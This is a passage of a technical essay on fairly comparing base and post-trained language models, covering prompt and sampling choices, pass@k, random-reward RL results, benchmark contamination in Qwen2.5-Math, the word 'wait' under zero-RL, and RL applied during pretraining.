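Without examples in the prompt, tuning seems to lower Llama 3 70B's score by 32.7 points. With eight examples, the drop is 3.9 points. The third column looks suspect even before we consider the method, because tuned Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 17 points lower than tuned Qwen3 0.6B. Something about the prompt or the answer format probably kept the larger models from getting credit, since Kimi K2 is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic.

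The 20 attempts were also generated very differently for the base and tuned models. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most likely first tokens and continues each one. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this helps a base model a great deal, because at least one of 20 openings is likely to lead to careful reasoning. A small language model then extracted the answers. The tuned models had to write their answers in JSON, a structured format, at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how much the samples vary, and at 0.05 they are nearly identical.

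Twenty near-identical answers are only slightly more likely to include a correct one than a single answer is. If a model solves a problem in one out of ten independent attempts, 20 attempts will include a correct answer 88% of the time, while 20 copies of its most likely answer will probably all be wrong. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left sampling the base and tuned models identically for future work. Until someone does this, their results show that base models do well with strong sampling, but not that tuning made the models worse.

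The results on harder mathematics also depend on the scoring program. On a set of 500 problems, Qwen3 14B's base model beat the tuned version by 10.8 points with one program and by 0.8 points with another. For Kimi K2, changing the program reversed which version scored higher.

Some of the medical scores are also duplicated across models. The base models of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, which come from different developers, have identical scores in six of the seven categories. In every category, one row for Qwen3 0.6B's base model with a worked example matches a row for the 8B base model without one. Copying errors seem the most likely explanation, so the reported advantage of the small base models on medical calculations shouldn't carry much weight.

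Base models may have a more reliable advantage at imitating people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and that the result held across prompt formats. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found the same for simulated survey answers with Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, although the 14B base model's answers were close to uniform. When post-training lowers a score like this, an under-elicited base model would make the loss look smaller than it is.

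### A fairer comparison

The main requirement is to put the same effort into every checkpoint. Researchers should test them all on the same questions and choose the prompts on a separate set of questions. In their smaller test, Khalil and Mourad picked the best wording for each model on the same 100 questions they used to score it. With 100 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 points, so the best of five equally good wordings could look nearly 5 points better than it is if their errors were independent. Khalil and Mourad warn about this themselves, and they fitted the settings for their competition entries on training data.

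Each checkpoint needs its own search for a prompt. The candidates should include plain text with worked examples, the chat template if the model has one, and several fixed openings. Wang and colleagues' method shows that a search can be cheap. They took the 20 most likely two-token openings and sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems. If p(a) is the share of samples that give answer a, they chose the opening with the lowest average value of

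H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a),

which is low when the samples agree with each other. This needs no answer key, and the chosen opening for Olmo 3 came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 that they tested. The search takes 9,600 answers, compared with 16,000 for one evaluation at their 32 samples per problem. Agreement can also reward a model that is consistently wrong, so where correct answers are available for the training problems, accuracy is the safer criterion.

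For tests without a correct answer, *Emulate or Estimate?* uses the prompts that made the model put the most probability on valid answers, regardless of how well those answers matched the human data. This rule is useful because choosing a prompt by its match with the human data risks tuning the result.

Each checkpoint should get the same number of samples and the same length limit. The "Okay" opening raised Olmo 3's average answer length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, so a tight limit could have hidden part of the opening's benefit. Wang and colleagues found that the opening still helped when lengths were equal, from 1,000 tokens upwards. The temperature should be high enough for the samples to differ, and researchers can choose it for each checkpoint in the same way as the prompt. They should also report how many answers the scoring program couldn't read, because a large difference between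 checkpoints is a sign of a formatting problem like Olmo 3's.

Finally, a study should report two comparisons. In the matched comparison, every checkpoint gets the same prompt, so the difference comes from the weights. In the best-case comparison, each checkpoint gets the prompt on which it scores highest. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) does most of this for Qwen2.5-7B, on a test where the model must list the acceptable answers to a problem. With the same plain-text prompt and three examples, the base model scored 0.384 and the instruct model 0.382. With its own chat template, the instruct model scored 0.417. The gain is therefore −0.002 with matched prompts and 0.033 when the instruct model uses its chat template. The base model had only one prompt, so trying more prompts on it might reduce the second figure.

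The chat template isn't always the best format for a tuned model. In Khalil and Mourad's competition, the tuned Gemma 3 27B did better with the completion system than with chat, and so did Mistral Small (0.615 against 0.613) and Qwen3 30B (0.551 against 0.534).

The base model must also be able to follow the matched prompt. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) placed the same six worked examples before every question, taken from rules that the test doesn't use. It then checked that each base model put at least 99% of its probability on "yes" or "no", the only valid answers. Researchers who work with a checkpoint from before midtraining should run this kind of check first, since that model has had the least training on instructions. Chang and colleagues' prompts were not quite matched, because they gave their instruct models an extra line of instructions. A study that reported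 the comparison both with and without such a line would show how much it matters.

The best score a prompt search finds is a lower bound on what the checkpoint can do. Even if a gain from post-training remains after a thorough search, another prompt might shrink it further. A habit such as refusing requests has no best score to search for, so a range of rates across several ordinary openings is more informative than a single rate.

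## Effects on studies of what reinforcement learning added

When given a well-chosen opening, Olmo 3 7B's base model solved slightly more competition problems than the version its developers trained further with reinforcement learning (RL). Results like this contribute to a dispute over whether RL teaches a language model new abilities, as some researchers think, or only makes it use abilities it already has more often. Both sides' results depend heavily on the starting model, and many of the best-known studies start from models whose pretraining data outsiders can't inspect.

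In most of these studies, a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. When researchers train a base model this way without supervised fine-tuning first, they call it zero-RL.

### Sampling the base model many times

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL lets a model solve problems that its starting model can't solve even with many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of passing is

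pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A large k, meaning many attempts per problem, gives a model credit for abilities that it rarely shows. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate per attempt from 10% to 80% on one problem and lowers it from 2% to 0% on another. With a single attempt, the average score rises from 6% to 40%. With 256 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves both problems and the trained model solves only the first.

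Yue and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained with zero-RL. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

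Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They conclude that a model's reasoning ability after RL is bounded by that of its base model.

That bound applies to a particular checkpoint, and Qwen 2.5's base models had already been through midtraining. In the coding comparisons, RL started from models that had already been fine-tuned. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces. These starting checkpoints are the right references for measuring what RL added, but comparing against them can't establish that the ability came from ordinary pretraining.

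Yue and colleagues' results suggest that the bound can change. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored well above the base model at every k. Midtraining on similar traces would probably raise a base model's pass@k too, and RL would then have less to add by this measure.

Pass@k is also a poor test when there are few possible answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small models from scratch to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Their accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, throughout pretraining, then rose as soon as RL began. RL may not have created the ability, because the pretraining data already contained a few long, correct demonstrations, and the models' answers grew longer during RL. Pass@k would have missed the rise in accuracy, because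 a model that guesses between two answers passes 97% of the time with five attempts.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer RL could push a model past its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that RL can do so with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

### Random rewards and leaked test questions

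If RL mostly brings out what a model already has, it might work even when the rewards carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by assigning rewards at random. They report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. A random-reward run works as a control because it removes only the information about which answers are right. By that comparison, 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on the information.

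The gains didn't carry over to other model families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RL with unreliable rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why it improved more than the other models.

Shao and colleagues blame the clipping rule in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The clipping rule stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction, say 20%. With random rewards, the increases and decreases should cancel out. But a token with a probability of 90% can rise by only 11% before it reaches 100%, so clipping never limits its increases,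 though it does limit some of its decreases. The net effect favours what the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included working through problems in the style of code.

The baseline may also have been too low. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports a prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the random rewards added. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, with official and standardised evaluations, and found discrepancies. They argue that RL should at least outperform better prompting alone.

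Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a similar problem with Qwen's chat template, which greatly lowered the base models' MATH-500 scores. Most of the apparent gain from RL only restored the scores the base models got without the template.

Their main explanation, however, is that the model had already seen the test. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word:

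| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Its completion rate fell to zero on the two newest tests, which is strong evidence that the older tests leaked into its training data.

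Qwen2.5-Math-7B had additional training on mathematics, and it completes two and a half times as many MATH-500 problems as Qwen2.5-7B, so much of the memorisation probably happened during that training. A study that used Qwen2.5-7B as the reference for measuring the effect of RL would count this memorisation as part of RL's gain.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the RL experiments on freshly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. They conclude that leaked questions, not strong mathematical ability, explain the earlier result. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

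They also report that correct rewards took the model beyond its original performance ceiling, which seems to contradict Yue and colleagues. But on MATH-500 they measured that ceiling as pass@16, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models. If the ceiling for arithmetic was also pass@16, the two results are compatible.

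The arithmetic test weakens the model-strength explanation but doesn't rule it out. Long arithmetic expressions are not just newer than competition problems but also a different kind of problem, and the habits that random rewards reinforce may not help with them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that accurate models benefit because they write few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. It also argues that its own training data didn't overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, but this relies on the developers' list of sources, which may be incomplete.

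### The same training from different checkpoints

With a fully open training run, researchers can hold the RL recipe fixed and change only the starting checkpoint. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 7B in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using newly generated arithmetic word problems that can't have leaked into the training data. They report each gain as an average over repeated runs.

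Early in main pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5. At the end of main pretraining, starting accuracy was 2.5%, and correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points while random rewards added 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of midtraining, starting accuracy was 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points.

Whether RL worked without correct rewards changed within about 0.1% of the model's training. The learning rate had probably fallen very little by then, so the new data is the more likely cause. Because the problems were new, leaked questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards.

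The result is fragile, however. The large average came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Large gains from random rewards appeared later in midtraining in Olmo 3 7B and never appeared in SmolLM2 1.7B.

Checkpoints with equal starting scores can respond differently to RL. Two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the problems before RL reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. A low starting score therefore doesn't show how much of the ability RL has to create.

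To test whether stronger models gain only because their sampled answers are better, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. Each row covers 16 runs:

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | End of main pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of main pretraining | 5B tokens into midtraining | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
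| 5B tokens into midtraining | End of main pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| 5B tokens into midtraining | 5B tokens into midtraining | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The midtrained checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers, so the gain doesn't depend only on the quality of the answers. But the best scores make the difference look larger than it is. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs barely improved on average. Picking the best run also requires knowing the right answers, which random rewards are supposed to exclude.

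In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from questions without content, so training probably made it better at using skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be as superficial as choosing its words better.

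Midtraining also changes how other model families respond to RL. Wu and colleagues, summarising what appears to be *OctoThinker* (2025), report that midtraining Llama models on high-quality mathematics improved their performance both before and after RL. Llama's poor response to RL may therefore be due as much to its late pretraining data as to anything else about the family.

### Olmo 3 RL-Zero and the word "wait"

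Olmo 3 RL-Zero was made by running zero-RL on the released Olmo 3 7B base model. Anyone can search the base model's public training data for test questions, and Ettinger and colleagues had already removed benchmark questions from the midtraining mix.

*Inherited, Not Invented* measured the mathematics version of RL-Zero on MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 52.3% in the base model to 84.9%, a gain of 32.6 points. Wang and colleagues measured a similar gain of 33 points with a different prompt, although their scores for both models were about 10 points lower.

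Even with the test questions removed, the model had trained on similar problems before RL, because one midtraining dataset imitates the training problems of MATH, the collection that MATH-500's questions come from. That earlier training affects the size of the RL gain but doesn't count as part of it.

The gain looks far larger when measured from the end of main pretraining, because *Inherited, Not Invented* reports a score of only 0.1% for that checkpoint. The score is probably that low mostly because the test failed to elicit abilities the model already had. The same checkpoint averaged 23.5% on Ettinger and colleagues' mathematics tests, which included easier problems and used different prompts.

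The paper mainly studies the word "wait", which developers had taken as a sign that RL teaches models to reconsider their work. It collected 18 zero-RL runs from base models that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the model still used the word less than 0.05 times per thousand tokens. One 32B model wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, when such base models were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 picked up the word.

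The one exception among the zero-RL models started from Qwen3-4B and used the word 0.29 times per thousand tokens after training. Qwen 3's pretraining included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data, and its report doesn't make clear whether that data included reasoning traces. The base model may already have had a latent tendency to use the word.

In Olmo 3, RL's measured contribution depends on the reference checkpoint and on whether the change is absolute or relative. The word's rate was 0.04 per thousand tokens at the end of main pretraining, 5.07 in the released base model and 12.68 after RL-Zero. RL therefore accounts for 60% of the total rise, but it multiplied the rate by 2.5, while the earlier stages had multiplied it by more than 100. The measured effect of RL was larger at a sampling temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0. At 0.6, RL raised the rate from 5.1 to 76.5, and 29.1%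 of the trained model's answers reached the length limit.

RL can also remove a behavior that fine-tuning introduced. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 reasoning traces until it wrote "wait" 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of their own RL recipe, it never wrote the word in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Comparing the original base model with the final one would show almost no sign of this behavior.

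Before the main experiments, they registered six predictions, based on how historical linguists describe ordinary words turning into grammatical markers. Most of the tests concern Olmo 3 RL-Zero:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The word's position and form become more fixed | Failed. Its position barely changed, and the share written "Wait," with a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5% |
| The word loses its connection to real errors | Failed. It became better at separating planted errors from correct steps |
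| Models use fewer alternatives, and at least 60% of revisions carry such a word | Failed. The alternatives narrowed in only one series, and only about half of revisions carried one |
| Inserting "Wait," after a correct step increasingly makes the model revise it | Inconclusive. The automated judge found an effect but agreed poorly with people, and the second measure failed its own check |
| Training settings control how fast these changes happen | Not tested |
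| Monitoring tools that take the word literally become less accurate | Not tested |

The claim that RL rarely introduces the word "wait" isn't one of these six. The researchers formulated it after seeing the first runs, then registered a 7B replication, in which the final model never wrote "wait" in 967,101 tokens. They also excluded released models whose published accuracy they couldn't come close to reproducing, a rule they added after some of those models had scored badly. Without that rule, the result still holds in 22 of 23 runs.

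This makes the claim more reliable than its late formulation suggests, but the claim is only about the word "wait", and a model can reconsider a step without writing it. RL's effect on the word's frequency also depends on the recipe. After 400 steps from the same Olmo 3 base, the released RL-Zero run had raised the frequency to 1.58 times the original, while the researchers' own recipe had lowered it to 0.81 times.

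### When reinforcement learning is part of pretraining

All these comparisons assume that the base model has had no RL, but several methods now apply RL to ordinary pretraining text by using the next token as the answer.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the model the beginning of a text and asks it to write out its reasoning before predicting the next token. The model does this several times for the same position. Each prediction earns a positive reward if it matches the actual token and zero otherwise.

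*RLP* (2025) rewards the reasoning for making the actual token more probable, even if it wasn't the model's top guess. If xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ the text before it and c the model's reasoning, the reward is

r = log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, c) − log p̄(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎).

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's own weights, which predicts the token without reasoning. If reasoning raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If reasoning lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69.

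Others have continued in this direction, including Li, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticises rewards based on the next token, because a single existing continuation is a poor check on whether the reasoning is logical. Its method, PreRL, instead rewards success on tasks with verifiable answers.

The right reference for RLP depends on how a developer schedules it. RLP's loss has no ordinary next-token term, so if a developer runs it as one block, the checkpoint immediately before that block is a natural reference. The difference between the checkpoints before and after the block still includes the effect of training on more text. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers need to train a second copy of the earlier checkpoint on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction.

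No such checkpoint exists if the developer alternates the two kinds of training. Let N be a stretch of next-token prediction and R a stretch of RL, and suppose the run is

N₁ → R₁ → N₂ → R₂.

The checkpoint after N₁ has had no RL, but it also hasn't been trained on the text in N₂. Every later checkpoint already includes some RL. Adding up the changes across R₁ and R₂ doesn't isolate what RL added, because N₂ may erase part of what R₁ taught or build on it. If each training step combines both losses, there is no boundary at which to measure the change.

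The reference then has to be a control run that trains on the same text with next-token prediction alone. If the RL model writes out reasoning for each prediction, it uses much more computation per token of text than the control. The control should therefore match the RL run's text when a study measures what RL adds to the same data, and its computation when a study tests whether the benefit of RL justifies the computation it uses.

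A released base model that had already had RL during pretraining would also complicate studies of later RL, even though it would still be labeled "base". Mao and colleagues left post-training checkpoints out of their experiments because earlier reward signals would have made the results harder to interpret, and the same problem would arise here.
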